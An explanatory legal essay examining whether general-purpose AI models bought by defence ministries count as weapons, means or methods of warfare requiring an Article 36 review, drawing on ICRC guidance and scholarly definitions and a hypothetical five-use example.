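# Is a general-purpose AI model a means or a method of warfare?

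## The duty to review new weapons, and what a general-purpose model is

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires a state that is working on or buying a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law. Lawyers call this a weapons review or an Article 36 review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) counts the article among the few rules of humanitarian law that bind states in peacetime as well as in war.

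The duty covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the treaty does not define these terms. In rough terms, a weapon is an instrument for injuring, killing, damaging or destroying, and a method of warfare is the way a force uses weapons and other means of warfare. Means of warfare include weapons and, on a wider reading, other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Armed forces now also buy general-purpose AI models, which their makers did not build for fighting. The same headquarters can use one of these models to write letters and to draw up a list of targets. Lawyers disagree about whether, and when, the duty to review applies to such a model.

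### What Article 36 requires

The duty arises when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts something new. A state that designs its own missile goes through all four stages, from early research to entry into service. For a state that buys a finished product, the duty usually arises only at acquisition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation at the origin of the Geneva Conventions. Its April 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, advises states to carry out the review as early as they can and always before use.

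The reviewer has to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" under the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the reviewing state. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, quoted in its guidance to reviewers, gives two examples. Poison is unlawful however a soldier uses it. A weapon that a soldier can aim precisely is lawful in itself, but using it against civilians is unlawful. The reviewer may therefore approve the weapon, halt the project, demand changes to the design or restrict how the armed forces use it. For a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, for example, the ICRC suggests attaching conditions to the approval, which then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures.

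A state reviewing a weapon must assess its normal or expected use. According to the ICRC's commentary, the state need not foresee every misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. The expected use is fairly clear for an artillery shell, but much less clear for a product that people buy because they can put it to uses nobody has listed yet.

The article also leaves each state to judge its own weapons. According to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), some states proposed a special international mechanism to assess new weapons while the Protocol was being drafted in the 1970s, but the proposal won little support and national reviews took its place. Government experts who met before the negotiations were thinking about lasers, microwaves and radiation devices, and also about an automated battlefield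 on which the soldier would matter less and less. Lawand (2006), in the ICRC's handbook *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, traces the underlying idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, whose parties reserved the right to come to an understanding about future improvements in armament.

Article 36 also does not prescribe a review procedure. The ICRC holds that each state party needs at least a permanent procedure that is mandatory for all arms development and procurement. Buchan reads the article more loosely. He accepts review by an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser, although he doubts that a commander could manage the technical side of reviewing a complex AI system. On either reading, somebody has to notice that a review is due, and a procedure tied to arms procurement may well miss a software licence that the ministry's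 office-services branch has signed.

Most states are bound by the Protocol. The ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024) lists 174 parties, and Andorra has joined since. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists the United States, Iran and Pakistan as having signed in 1977 but never ratified. India, Israel and Türkiye are not on the list.

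It is disputed whether the duty also binds states outside the treaty. Lawand argues that it arguably does, because a state that may not use unlawful weapons has to make sure that the weapons it acquires are lawful. Buchan is more cautious about calling Article 36 customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have joined. He cites a 2019 count in which fewer than twenty countries were known to carry out reviews, and the practice of states outside the treaty gives little support for a customary duty. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and has declared that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews but does not accept that it is legally required to conduct them.

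Buchan finds that all states have a duty to review new weapons under Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It requires a review only before a weapon reaches the battlefield, and only against humanitarian law, while Article 36 applies from the first study onwards and covers all the international law that binds the state. Under the narrower duty, a state could therefore sign a contract to buy a model and leave the legal review until later.

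### The rules a reviewer applies

In the order the ICRC sets out, the reviewer first looks for a treaty or customary rule that bans or restricts the particular weapon, as the conventions on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines do. If there is none, the reviewer turns to the general rules that govern all weapons, means and methods. Where no rule exists at all, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still apply. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) note in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the white paper of a Harvard study group, that there is no global agreement on the military uses of AI. A reviewer looking for a specific rule on AI will therefore find little and will have to rely mostly on the general rules.

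Some of these rules concern the weapon itself. The Protocol prohibits weapons and methods of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, those that a force cannot direct at a specific military objective, and those intended or expected to cause environmental damage that is at once widespread, long-term and severe.

Other rules concern the conduct of an attack, and four terms from them recur throughout the debate on AI:

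- An *attack* is an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence".
- *Distinction* is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against the military side. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage.
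- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- *Precautions* are the steps that people who plan or decide on an attack must take. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military.

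Commanders usually apply the rules on attacks case by case, on the facts available at the time. A reviewer, perhaps working years earlier, can ask only whether the weapon's characteristics and foreseeable effects allow lawful use in the situations for which the state wants it. The parties must also take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only attacks, so this duty can cover software that plays no part in an attack.

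### What a general-purpose model is

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. The numbers inside it, called *weights*, determine which output each input produces. *Training* sets the weights. A computer feeds the model a piece of data, such as a sentence with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text, images and computer code. They choose the data and the procedure but do not program each ability individually, and they learn much of what a model can do only by testing it afterwards.

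Older models typically did one job, such as recognising a type of vehicle in aerial photographs. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, learns broad patterns from its data and can do many kinds of task. Mishra and colleagues trace these models to a 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

A user can adapt a general-purpose model to a new task in two ways, neither of which requires building a new model. The cheaper way is to write an instruction, which takes minutes and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The other is *fine-tuning*, a further and much shorter round of training on selected examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. An army might fine-tune a model on its own report formats or on images of enemy vehicles.

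It also matters where the weights are. Many customers send requests to a model whose weights stay on the supplier's servers. The supplier can then refuse certain requests, replace the model with a newer version or cut off access. A customer that holds the weights runs the model on its own machines, can fine-tune it freely and can use it without any outside connection, and the supplier may never learn what the model is used for. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a supplier's model on servers that a government controls.

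Governments do buy in this way. Mishra and colleagues report that Google, Meta and OpenAI first banned military use of their models but later dropped the bans, which gave smaller states that cannot afford to train their own models a way to use existing ones. They also report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a foundation model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja compare some of these purchases to buying a service rather than goods, because the product keeps changing after the sale.

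On its own, a model only produces output, such as text, numbers or images. It becomes an *AI system* when somebody connects it to software, data, tools and permissions. A *decision-support system* gives a human information or recommendations, and the human decides. An *agent* is a model that takes actions itself through software tools. The surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model requests a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions; for example, the same model may be able to read a database in one system and delete it in another.

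### One model, five uses

A defence ministry in a state that is party to the Protocol might license one general-purpose model under a contract that mentions staff paperwork. Over the next two years, its branches might find other uses for the model.

| Use | What goes into the model | What comes out | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff paperwork | Forms, letters, duty rosters | Drafts | A clerk corrects and sends them |
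| Intelligence summaries | Intercepted messages, patrol reports | A daily digest | Analysts and commanders read it |
| Ranking targets | Sensor data, intelligence on possible targets | An ordered list with reasons | An officer decides what to attack |
| Steering an armed drone | Camera images, position data | Flight commands | The drone carries them out |
| Cyber operations | A goal and a set of hacking tools | A series of commands | Software runs them on the adversary's network |

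For the first three uses, the supplier's service may be enough. The drone has to keep flying when it loses its radio link, so the ministry needs a copy of the model's weights on board, probably from a smaller version, and may fine-tune it on flight images. For cyber operations, the ministry sets the model up as an agent and permits it to act on somebody else's computers. In each case, much of the difference between a clerk's tool and something that can do damage comes from what the ministry has built around the model.

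The label matters first because it determines whether the ministry must do a review. If a use is not a "weapon, means or method of warfare", Article 36 does not apply and the ministry may go ahead without a review, though it can choose to do one. The law still requires an officer who attacks from a ranked list to verify the target and weigh the civilian harm. But without a review, the whole burden falls on that officer, who has little time, and no one has checked beforehand whether the list is good enough to support the decision.

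The label also affects which rules the reviewer applies. Reviews have traditionally centred on the law of weapons, which bans particular arms and indiscriminate ones. Goussac and Liivoja expect reviews of military AI to also cover the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, as well as fields outside humanitarian law such as human rights law, environmental law and the law of the sea. They observe that some applications, such as an autonomous weapon that uses AI to select targets, fit the established categories neatly, while others, such as an AI-enabled vessel that gathers intelligence and is not designed to cause physical harm, do not.

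A reviewer also needs evidence of how reliably a system works, and for a licensed model, the company that made it holds much of that evidence. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets get in the way of sharing it. A ministry that knows before it signs that it will owe a review can write access to test results into the contract. If it finds out two years later, when a targeting cell has already started using a model bought for paperwork, it has to rely on the supplier to share them voluntarily.

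## What "weapon", "means" and "method" of warfare mean

The states that negotiated the Protocol made no effort to define these terms. Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of cyber capabilities and operations as weapons, means, or methods*, quote conference records in which the negotiators admit this and suggest that a drafting committee might look at the wording again. The final text uses the terms inconsistently. Article 35 limits the choice of "methods or means of warfare" in one paragraph and bans certain "weapons, projectiles and material and methods of warfare" in the next. Article 57 deals with means and methods "of attack". Only Article 36 lists weapon, means and method side by side. A lawyer cannot tell from the text alone whether "means" is another word for weapons or a larger class of equipment that includes them.

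Most lawyers start from the ICRC's 1987 commentary. Its passage on Article 35 says that "methods and means" cover weapons "in the widest sense" and the way in which a force uses them. Its passage on Article 51 says that means are generally the weapons and methods are generally how a force uses them. Biller and Schmitt point out that the passage on Article 36 does not explain the words and mostly discusses weapons and their normal use. The commentary therefore gives two categories, equipment and ways of fighting with it, but leaves open what equipment the "widest sense" includes.

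### Weapons and weapon systems

"Weapon" is the least difficult of the three terms. Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument with which a force can carry out an attack in the legal sense. Many military manuals use similar definitions. The US Army's covers arms, munitions, mechanisms and devices that have "an intended effect of injuring, destroying, or disabling" enemy personnel or property. The British manual doesn't define the term but lists examples, from bayonets and swords to lasers and nuclear weapons.

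Lawyers disagree about whether an object must be designed to do harm to count as a weapon. Biller and Schmitt hold that it must. By this definition, a soldier who kills an enemy with a rock has not used a weapon in the legal sense, but a small club made for hitting people is a weapon. Without this condition, they argue, the category would be so broad that nobody could sensibly apply the rules on weapons. The Geneva Academy's online *Weapons Law Encyclopedia* has a looser working definition that includes devices "constructed, adapted, or used" to kill, injure or cause damage, so use alone can be enough.

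This disagreement matters for any civilian product that ends up on a battlefield. If classification depends on design, the product stays outside the category until somebody adapts it for fighting, but if use can be enough, it falls inside as soon as a unit fights with it.

Few modern weapons work alone. A guided missile needs a launcher and a way of finding its target, so several states, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland, review "weapon systems" as well as weapons. Buchan treats a radar, a sensor or software as an *integral element* of the weapon system if it is critical to enabling the attack, in which case the reviewer has to assess it together with the weapon.

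Buchan's example comes from a paper that the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted in 2017 to a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons. The two governments hold that if a ministry buys a targeting sensor and installs it as a part or critical component of a missile system, the review of the missile must consider the sensor too. This makes sense because a missile that homes in on whatever its sensor picks out can be no better than the sensor at telling a tank from a bus. But the review covers the sensor only as a component. The governments' example gives no reason to review the same sensor if the ministry buys it for a watchtower with no missile attached.

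Buchan applies the same idea to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system. Iron Dome identifies incoming rockets and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, works out when it is safe to intercept them given the falling debris, decides to fire, and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. He treats all of this as one weapon system because the steps from identifying the target to engaging it form an uninterrupted chain.

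The unbroken chain is a slightly different test from the one in the missile example. The missile's sensor qualifies as part of the weapon system because the missile depends on it, whereas Iron Dome's computers qualify because nothing comes between their output and the launch. The tests can give different answers for a separate radar whose crew telephones positions to a gun battery, since the battery may depend completely on the radar even though people relay the information. Buchan calls the question of where a weapon system ends "rather academic", since equipment outside it will probably need review as a means of warfare. The question matters more for a state such as the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

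### Narrow and wide readings of "means"

Article 36 lists "means" alongside "weapon", but Biller and Schmitt doubt that the drafters intended a distinction, and they use "means of warfare" for weapons and weapon systems together. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by international experts on how existing law applies to cyber operations, takes a similar view. It defines a weapon as the part of a system that causes the injury or damage, and treats weapons and weapon systems as means of warfare. Its experts also accepted that software used or designed to carry out a cyber attack can be a means of warfare.

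William Boothby's textbook on weapons law defines means of warfare as weapons, weapons platforms and associated equipment "used directly to deliver force during hostilities". Under this definition, a bomber is a means of warfare, and so is the rack that releases its bombs. Many later writers have borrowed the definition, including Demeyere and Ruys, who quote it in *Means and Methods of Warfare*. They also describe a consensus that "means of warfare" covers weapons and the systems that launch and deliver them.

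That consensus is not complete. In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, McClelland (2003) had already proposed a wider definition. He suggested reading "means" and "methods" together, so that they include equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. McClelland was a British Army lawyer who reviewed the army's land equipment, though he wrote in a personal capacity. Buchan adopts his definition and presents it as the typical modern one.

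Boothby's definition requires equipment to deliver force directly, while McClelland's requires it to make a direct difference to how well a military force can attack. Equipment that opens a route, finds a target or calculates where to aim delivers no force, so it generally falls outside Boothby's definition unless it belongs to a particular weapon, but it can fall within McClelland's.

Biller and Schmitt defend the narrow reading by looking for what accepted weapons have in common, from those that work by blunt force and blast to those that use radiation, poison or disease. They conclude that each weapon inflicts the harm itself, with no other device or action in between, and call this a *terminal effect*. They rule out the transfer of energy as the common feature because biological agents do harm without it, and immediate or visible harm because the effects of radiation may take years to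 appear. In their view, a mobile phone that sets off a roadside bomb is not a means of warfare, because the bomb does the killing. Nor is a transmitter that lures enemy soldiers into an ambush by sending them a false order.

Biller and Schmitt derive the test entirely from things that everybody already accepts as weapons, so something that does harm in a new way may fail it only because it is new. This is a weakness, because Article 36 is about new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Applying the test, they conclude that computer code can never be a means of warfare, although they accept that a cyber operation can be a method. The Tallinn Manual, which Schmitt edited, had taken the opposite view of code two years earlier.

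### Five pieces of equipment

Applying these definitions to ordinary military equipment shows where they agree and differ. The writers give some of the answers below, and the others follow from the wording of their definitions.

| Equipment | Part of a weapon system? | Means of warfare for Boothby? | Means of warfare for McClelland? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rifle scope | Yes, if it is critical to the rifle's use | Probably | Yes |
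| Radar that guides a missile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radar that only watches the sky | No | No | Only if it also works out targets |
| Supply truck | No | No | No |
| Mine-clearing vehicle | No | No | Yes |
| Slide deck for a targeting meeting | No | No | No |

A rifle scope injures nobody, and a rifle will fire without one, but a sniper rifle depends on its scope to hit the right person at long range, and accuracy is a large part of what a reviewer judges. Governments have differed on whether equipment like this counts as a weapon. Lawand quotes a 2005 Australian instruction that listed "targeting devices" among weapons, which would cover a scope. She also quotes a definition proposed by a US Defense Department working group that confines weapon systems to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would exclude a scope bought separately. Australia has since replaced its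 instruction with guidance that defines a weapon by the harm it is designed or intended to cause.

Writers differ on which radars are covered. Biller and Schmitt count a radar that guides a weapon to its target as part of a weapon system, but they exclude an aircraft that only listens to enemy signals, and even one that jams enemy radar. McClelland would probably exclude a radar that merely shows where aircraft are, since he excludes systems that pass on or display data. Buchan may include more radars. He cites with approval the view that a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes information for use in targeting, which a radar could do without calculating a target. He accepts that the answer depends on how the equipment works and what role it will have on the battlefield.

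Even the wide reading excludes the supply truck. An army without ammunition cannot attack for long, so in a loose sense the truck adds to its offensive capability, as do field kitchens and beds. But McClelland requires the effect to be direct, which rules out such things, although he gives no rule for how many causal steps are too many.

The truck is a harder case if somebody mounts a rocket launcher on it or fills it with explosives for a suicide attack. Biller and Schmitt still say that it is not a weapon system, because nobody designed the truck for such attacks. Under the Geneva Academy's wording, the converted truck could itself be a weapon. Even on Biller and Schmitt's account, the rockets and explosives are weapons, so a state that planned to field such trucks would still have to conduct some review.

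McClelland gives the example of a mine-clearing vehicle, which ploughs or flails a lane through a minefield. It delivers no force against the enemy, so it falls outside Boothby's definition, yet an attacking force may be unable to move without it. McClelland concedes that its characteristics may raise no legal problem, but he would include it because it contributes directly to the attack. Reviewers will often find no problem under this approach, but a lawyer will decide whether there is one, rather than the officer who ordered the vehicle.

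The slide deck is not a means of warfare on any reading. McClelland excludes a system that arranges data into a picture of where military formations are, or moves data without changing its content. A deck that maps enemy positions fits this description. He takes a different view of a system that analyses target data and produces a target solution, because it is "an integral part of the targeting decision process". Software that chose and ordered the targets on the slides could therefore be a means of warfare even though the slides are not. For Boothby, neither the software nor the slides deliver force.

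### Methods and everyday tactics

A method of warfare is a way of fighting. But armies have thousands of ways of doing things, from bombing doctrine to the drill for crossing a road under fire, and nobody suggests a legal review of each one.

Buchan, following the Dutch and Swiss paper, limits methods of warfare to the "structural" use of a weapon or means of warfare, which excludes the particular tactics, techniques and procedures of soldiers on the battlefield. One of his examples of a method is high-altitude bombing. An air force that adopts it settles on a general way of using its aircraft and bombs, and a reviewer can study the effects on accuracy in advance. A pilot's decision to approach one bridge from the north because of the wind gives a reviewer nothing comparable to study. Buchan also counts as methods attacks that overwhelm a computer network with traffic and the use of AI-enabled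 drones in swarms.

McClelland excludes tactics, techniques and procedures as well. He adds that rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, belong to a specific operation, so equipment reviewers cannot anticipate them. Lawand's guide for the ICRC, by contrast, includes both tactics and rules of engagement in the review.

Expert manuals also use "method" more broadly than Buchan does. The Tallinn Manual defines cyber methods as the "tactics, techniques, and procedures" by which hostilities are conducted, almost exactly the phrase Buchan and McClelland use for what they leave out. A 2013 Harvard manual on air and missile warfare counts as methods both general categories of operation, such as bombing, and special tactics used in an attack, such as high-altitude bombing. Buchan and the Harvard manual therefore agree that high-altitude bombing is a method, but for different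 reasons.

Buchan's narrower line fits Article 36 better, because a state cannot adopt a platoon's improvisation in the way it can adopt a doctrine. A review system that had to approve every change in drill would also be unworkable. But "structural" is vague. A procedure that one brigade invents may spread through an army for years before anybody writes it into doctrine, and on Buchan's test it is hard to say when it became a method.

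A method does not have to involve a weapon. The Protocol prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare, which a force can do by keeping food out. Biller and Schmitt give the use of human shields as another example. The Tallinn Manual adds that interfering with an enemy's communications may be a method of warfare even when it does not amount to an attack. Biller and Schmitt therefore reject definitions that describe methods only as ways of using weapons.

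### The same words in different articles

What a label means in practice depends on the rule that uses it. Article 51 bans methods and means that a force cannot aim at a military objective, and those whose effects it cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Biller and Schmitt's example of the first kind is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, whose guidance was so crude that hitting a military target was almost a matter of luck. Their example of the second is a persistent chemical dropped from the air, which spreads wherever the wind takes it. The ban on superfluous injury is in Article 35.

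These prohibitions make sense for things that strike or injure. There is little point in asking whether a mine-clearing vehicle can be aimed at a military objective or causes unnecessary suffering, so calling it a means of warfare has hardly any effect under Articles 35 and 51. A narrow reading of "means" therefore suits these articles well.

Article 57 requires precautions in attack, including in the choice of means and methods. In practice, an attacker compares the available ways of achieving a result and, among those that would work about equally well, picks the one that does the least damage to civilians. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war gives selecting appropriate weapons and aim points as an example. Biller and Schmitt treat choosing a weapon as a choice of means and choosing an aim point as a choice of method.

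An aim point is far from a structural use of a weapon, since a squadron may pick dozens in a night. If it is a method under Article 57, then "method" must be broader there than Buchan and McClelland make it under Article 36. This is reasonable, because Article 57 applies to a particular attack, with a known target and surroundings, so the smallest details of how to carry it out matter. Article 36 applies to the state, perhaps years earlier, when nobody knows the target and the state can review only the general features of a weapon or a way of fighting.

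In other cases Article 57 is narrower than Article 36. Jamming an enemy's radio network may be a method of warfare, and so subject to an Article 36 review, but it is not an attack if it harms nobody and damages nothing. The Article 57 duty to choose among means and methods of attack then does not apply. Biller and Schmitt note that the jamming party still has the general duty of constant care for civilians, whether or not the jamming is a method of warfare or an attack.

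They still favour a single meaning for "means" throughout. They think the drafters wanted broad coverage in both articles and did not intend fine distinctions between weapons, weapon systems and means. A single meaning gives certainty, since a lawyer who has classified equipment for one article does not have to classify it again for the next. A supporter of the narrow reading can add that Article 36 tests equipment against the rest of the Protocol, and that it is pointless to test something if the prohibitions on means cannot apply to it.

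But a review under Article 36 covers the rules on attacks as well as those prohibitions. Software that calculates where to aim can lead attackers to hit the wrong building, even though it delivers no force itself. If "means" is read narrowly under Article 36, a state may field that software with no legal check, and the first lawyer to consider it may be the one advising a commander during an operation. A wide reading would at worst lead to some unnecessary reviews. This is a good reason to prefer McClelland's reading for Article 36, whatever the word means under Article 51. However, his reading is one reviewer's proposal that scholars have taken up, and states are free to reject it.

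The label "method" also matters for states outside the Protocol. During the negotiations, delegates recognised that including methods "would make an important change in the law". The experts who wrote the 2013 Harvard manual found that customary law requires every state to review a new weapon before fielding it, but they did not find enough state practice to say the same of methods. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that customary law requires states to review cyber means of warfare, but they disagreed about cyber methods. On these views, a state that has not joined the Protocol may have to review a new capability if it is a means of warfare, but not if it is only a method.

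## What the ICRC asks states to review

In the ICRC's 2006 Guide, Lawand lists what states should review and describes how to do it, which gives ministries more practical help than definitions can. The Guide isn't binding, because the ICRC can offer its reading of the Protocol but only states make the law. Lawand calls the Guide's questions about procedure "indicative".

The Guide still carries weight, partly because Lawand based it on what some governments were already doing. Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States had shared their review procedures with the ICRC, and Lawand cites these procedures for several items on the list, such as Norway's directive for the inclusion of tactics. A government that thinks the list is too long is therefore disagreeing with other governments as well as with the ICRC. But only six states had shared their procedures, and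 a state could fairly reply that Norway's internal orders do not bind it.

### The list

Lawand describes the scope of Article 36 as "very broad" and includes:

- weapons of every type, lethal or not, and weapon systems
- the ways in which a force is to use these weapons under its doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement, operating procedures and countermeasures
- all weapons that a state acquires, whether a manufacturer develops them to military specifications or the state buys them off the shelf
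- a weapon that a state is acquiring for the first time, even if the technology is old
- an existing weapon that a state modifies in a way that alters its function, and any weapon that a state modifies after reviewing it
- an existing weapon whose legality may change because the state has joined a new treaty

In the Guide, "weapons" is shorthand for weapons, means and methods together, so the word does not exclude equipment that injures nobody.

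A licensed general-purpose model fits the descriptions of an off-the-shelf purchase and a first acquisition. The ministry cannot avoid a review by pointing out that the supplier sells the same model to banks, or that an allied army has used it for years. But these two items concern how and when a state obtains a weapon, so they apply only to something that is already a weapon, means or method of warfare. They do not make ordinary office software subject to review.

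The item on ways of using weapons is more likely to bring the model under review. Suppose the ministry issues an operating procedure under which a targeting cell works down the model's ranked list and the artillery fires at whatever an officer approves. That procedure is a way of using artillery, so it should be reviewed. The reviewer cannot assess it without asking how good the list is, so the model is reviewed too, even though nobody has called it a weapon. Letters and duty rosters would not lead to a review under this item, because they do not affect how a unit uses its weapons. Intelligence summaries are harder to classify, because a commander may read the same summary before choosing a target or before repairing a bridge.

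The model on board the armed drone is part of a weapon system, and installing it in a drone the ministry already owns would also be a modification. The item on new treaties could require the ministry to review the drone again after approving it, if states adopt the treaty on autonomous weapons that the ICRC has been asking for and the ministry's government joins it.

### Cases of doubt

Lawand advises asking the weapons review authority if there is any doubt about whether a device or system is a weapon. This is sensible, and answering the question takes far less work than a full review. But the advice only helps if somebody has a doubt, and the official who signs a software licence may have none. It also concerns systems that somebody proposes to study, develop or acquire, and a targeting cell that starts using a model the ministry already has may not think it is doing any of these.

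Two of Lawand's procedural suggestions would help more. One is to require every office that acquires, modifies or adopts weapons to submit them for review. The other is to let reviewers open a review on their own initiative, as they can in Norway and Sweden. Reviewers with that power and access to the ministry's list of software licences could ask each branch how it was using the model.

### Judging a weapon with its method

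Lawand holds that a reviewer cannot assess a weapon apart from the method by which a force will use it. The same weapon may pass the review when used in one way and fail when used in another, and Lawand says this is why Article 36 asks about "some or all circumstances". The reviewer therefore has to consider how the force expects to use the weapon on the battlefield, as well as its design and intended purpose.

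This rules out blanket approval of a general-purpose model. A model poses little risk to civilians when it ranks warships on the open sea, but the same model might lead an army to bomb homes if it ranks city buildings from sensor data that is several days old. A certificate that the model is lawful would not help a commander in either situation.

The Guide's age shows in the evidence that Lawand asks reviewers to gather. The accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism are relevant to software that ranks targets, but the size of the expected wound, the likely death rate among victims and the damage to the environment have little to do with it. Lawand wants legal, military, medical, environmental and arms-technology experts to take part. To review a model, the ministry would also need people who can test software and who understand how officers respond to a machine's answers. Lawand's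 recommendation that reviewers have the power to order any tests they need would be useful here.

### The buyer's own review

A state that buys a weapon from another state or on the commercial market has to do its own review. According to Lawand, it cannot just rely on the seller's opinion that the weapon is lawful, or on another state's evaluation. It should get all the relevant data from the seller and do the review while it is studying the purchase, and in any case before it signs. According to the ICRC's account of a 2016 round table in Sanremo, this is because states have different legal obligations and interpret even the same obligations differently. At the round table, the ICRC legal adviser Gilles Giacca said that many states rely on information from manufacturers and on other states' reviews instead of doing their own.

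The ministry can use the supplier's test results and usage rules as evidence in its review, but they cannot replace it. The supplier may have tested thoroughly for the problems its office customers have without checking whether the model can tell an ambulance from an armoured truck in bad light. An ally's approval is also of limited use, since the ally may have fine-tuned the model, connected it to different tools or joined different treaties. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the ICRC encourages technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products. A careful assessment makes the ministry's review easier.

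### Conditions on approval

A reviewer can attach conditions to an approval or demand changes to the design, and Swedish reviewers may also urge the ministry to consider a different project. If the reviewer finds that the law prohibits the weapon outright, Lawand considers the state legally required to stop the purchase.

A reviewer might approve target ranking on condition that the model ranks only vehicles and military installations, and that an officer examines the underlying images before each attack. These conditions are harder to enforce for a model than for a shell, because a user can give the model a new task by typing an instruction. The ministry should back them with technical limits, for example by giving the model access to targeting data only through the system the reviewer approved. Lawand also asks states to review a weapon again whenever new evidence emerges about its performance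 or effects, even after they have bought it. For a model, that evidence may come mainly from the units that use it, so the ministry would have to collect their reports.

### What the ICRC has said about AI

In 2016 the ICRC said it was updating the Guide in consultation with states. No revised edition seems to have appeared in the ten years since, and the ICRC's online casebook still has the 2006 text, which does not mention AI. A ministry therefore has to work out the ICRC's position on AI from later documents, most of which the ICRC wrote for other purposes.

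In its 2024 report *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, the ICRC expressed concern about armed forces' growing reliance on AI to inform decisions on whom or what to attack. It warned that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would kill civilians faster and on a larger scale. It also criticised readings of the law that protect civilian objects only against physical damage, and noted that many states already treat a cyber operation that disables a computer system as an attack. If a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, their reading makes more hacking tools weapons and so subject to review.

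The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which it sent in April of that year, contains specific recommendations on legal review. The UN General Assembly had asked for views on military AI, and the ICRC attached a set of "preliminary" recommendations on decision-support systems to its reply. On legal reviews it distinguishes two groups of systems:

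- States *must* review a decision-support system that is part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which a force is expected to use one. Here the ICRC cites Article 36.
- States *should consider* reviewing every other decision-support system involved in military decisions to use force or to detain people, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". Here it cites Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, on which Buchan bases a general duty to review weapons.

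The phrase "at a minimum" leaves room for a state to regard the wider review as a legal duty, but the ICRC does not say that it is one. This caution makes sense, especially for detention. A system that recommends whom to intern may do serious harm, but it is hard to describe as a weapon or a way of fighting, so Article 36 is a weak basis for reviewing it.

The submission's main text is less clear than its recommendations. In the main text, the ICRC applies the legal review requirement to AI that influences how a force uses its weapons, which it treats as part of the method of warfare. In the next sentence, it says states "should also" review decision-making systems that affect the use of weapons, enable cyber operations or play a part in detention. A system that affects the use of a weapon presumably influences how the force uses it, so reviewing the same system appears to be both legally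 required and recommended. The recommendations are the better guide, since the ICRC wrote them specifically for these systems.

The ICRC does not discuss the ministry's five uses, but its wording suggests the following answers.

| Use | What the 2025 submission implies |
| --- | --- |
| Staff paperwork | No review |
| Intelligence summaries | Good practice if they inform decisions to use force or detain people; a legal duty if they are part of the process of using a weapon |
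| Ranking targets | A legal duty if the procedure for using a weapon includes the list; otherwise good practice |
| Steering an armed drone | A legal duty, because the model is part of a weapon |
| Cyber operations | States "should" review AI in decision-making that enables them |

Much depends on what counts as part of the process of using a weapon. The list is a clear case when an artillery unit receives its targets from it, but a digest that dozens of people read for different reasons is not. The ICRC does not define this process more precisely.

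The ICRC's recommendation on reviews does not mention general-purpose models. It covers systems and what armed forces do with them, so signing a licence for a model would not in itself trigger a review. Other ICRC recommendations would be hard to meet with such a model. Before adopting a decision-support system, a force should ask whether it ought to use one at all, and whether the system has clear and well-defined goals. It should then restrict the system to tasks and contexts for which it has been specifically and rigorously tested and reviewed. A ministry could follow this advice with a general-purpose model, but it would lose much of the flexibility it paid for.

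The ICRC also asks for a more extensive review than Lawand did in 2006. It asks reviewers to consider how people behave when they use the system, including *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. An officer under pressure may approve every target on the list and become, in the ICRC's words, a "human rubber stamp". A reviewer who tested only the model's accuracy would miss this. If the officer checks nothing, their approval adds no protection for civilians, however good the written procedure is.

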